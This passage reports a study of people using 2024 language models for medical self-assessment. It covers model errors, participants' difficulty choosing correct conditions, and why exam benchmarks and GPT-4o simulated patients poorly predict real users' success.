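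Other errors came more clearly from the models. Some models gave a good answer and then added wrong ones as the participant supplied more details. Two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

The second fall was larger, at 34 points or more, and happened after a model had already mentioned a relevant condition. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of these were correct, so people ignoring good advice does not fully explain the fall. The participants' final lists were 38.7% correct, which means people could barely pick out the good suggestions. An assistant that understood what they needed would have helped them choose.

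The models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions and make fewer mistakes. The participants were also reading about symptoms instead of feeling them. But the study's comparison with other tests is relevant to newer models too. The models typically passed a set of medical exam questions on the same conditions, but their scores were largely unrelated to how well people did with their help. In several cases, the model scored above 80% on the exam questions while users' success rate was below 20%.

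Simulated patients were also a poor substitute for people. Bean, Payne and colleagues had GPT-4o play the patient, and it named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than the human participants. Its results also varied too little, because for 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, it chose the right course of action either in all ten attempts or in none. Its success at naming conditions was unrelated to which scenarios real people found difficult. Tests with simulated users can still show that a model loses track of a request under controlled conditions, but their failure rates may be a poor guide to how often real users will have the same trouble.
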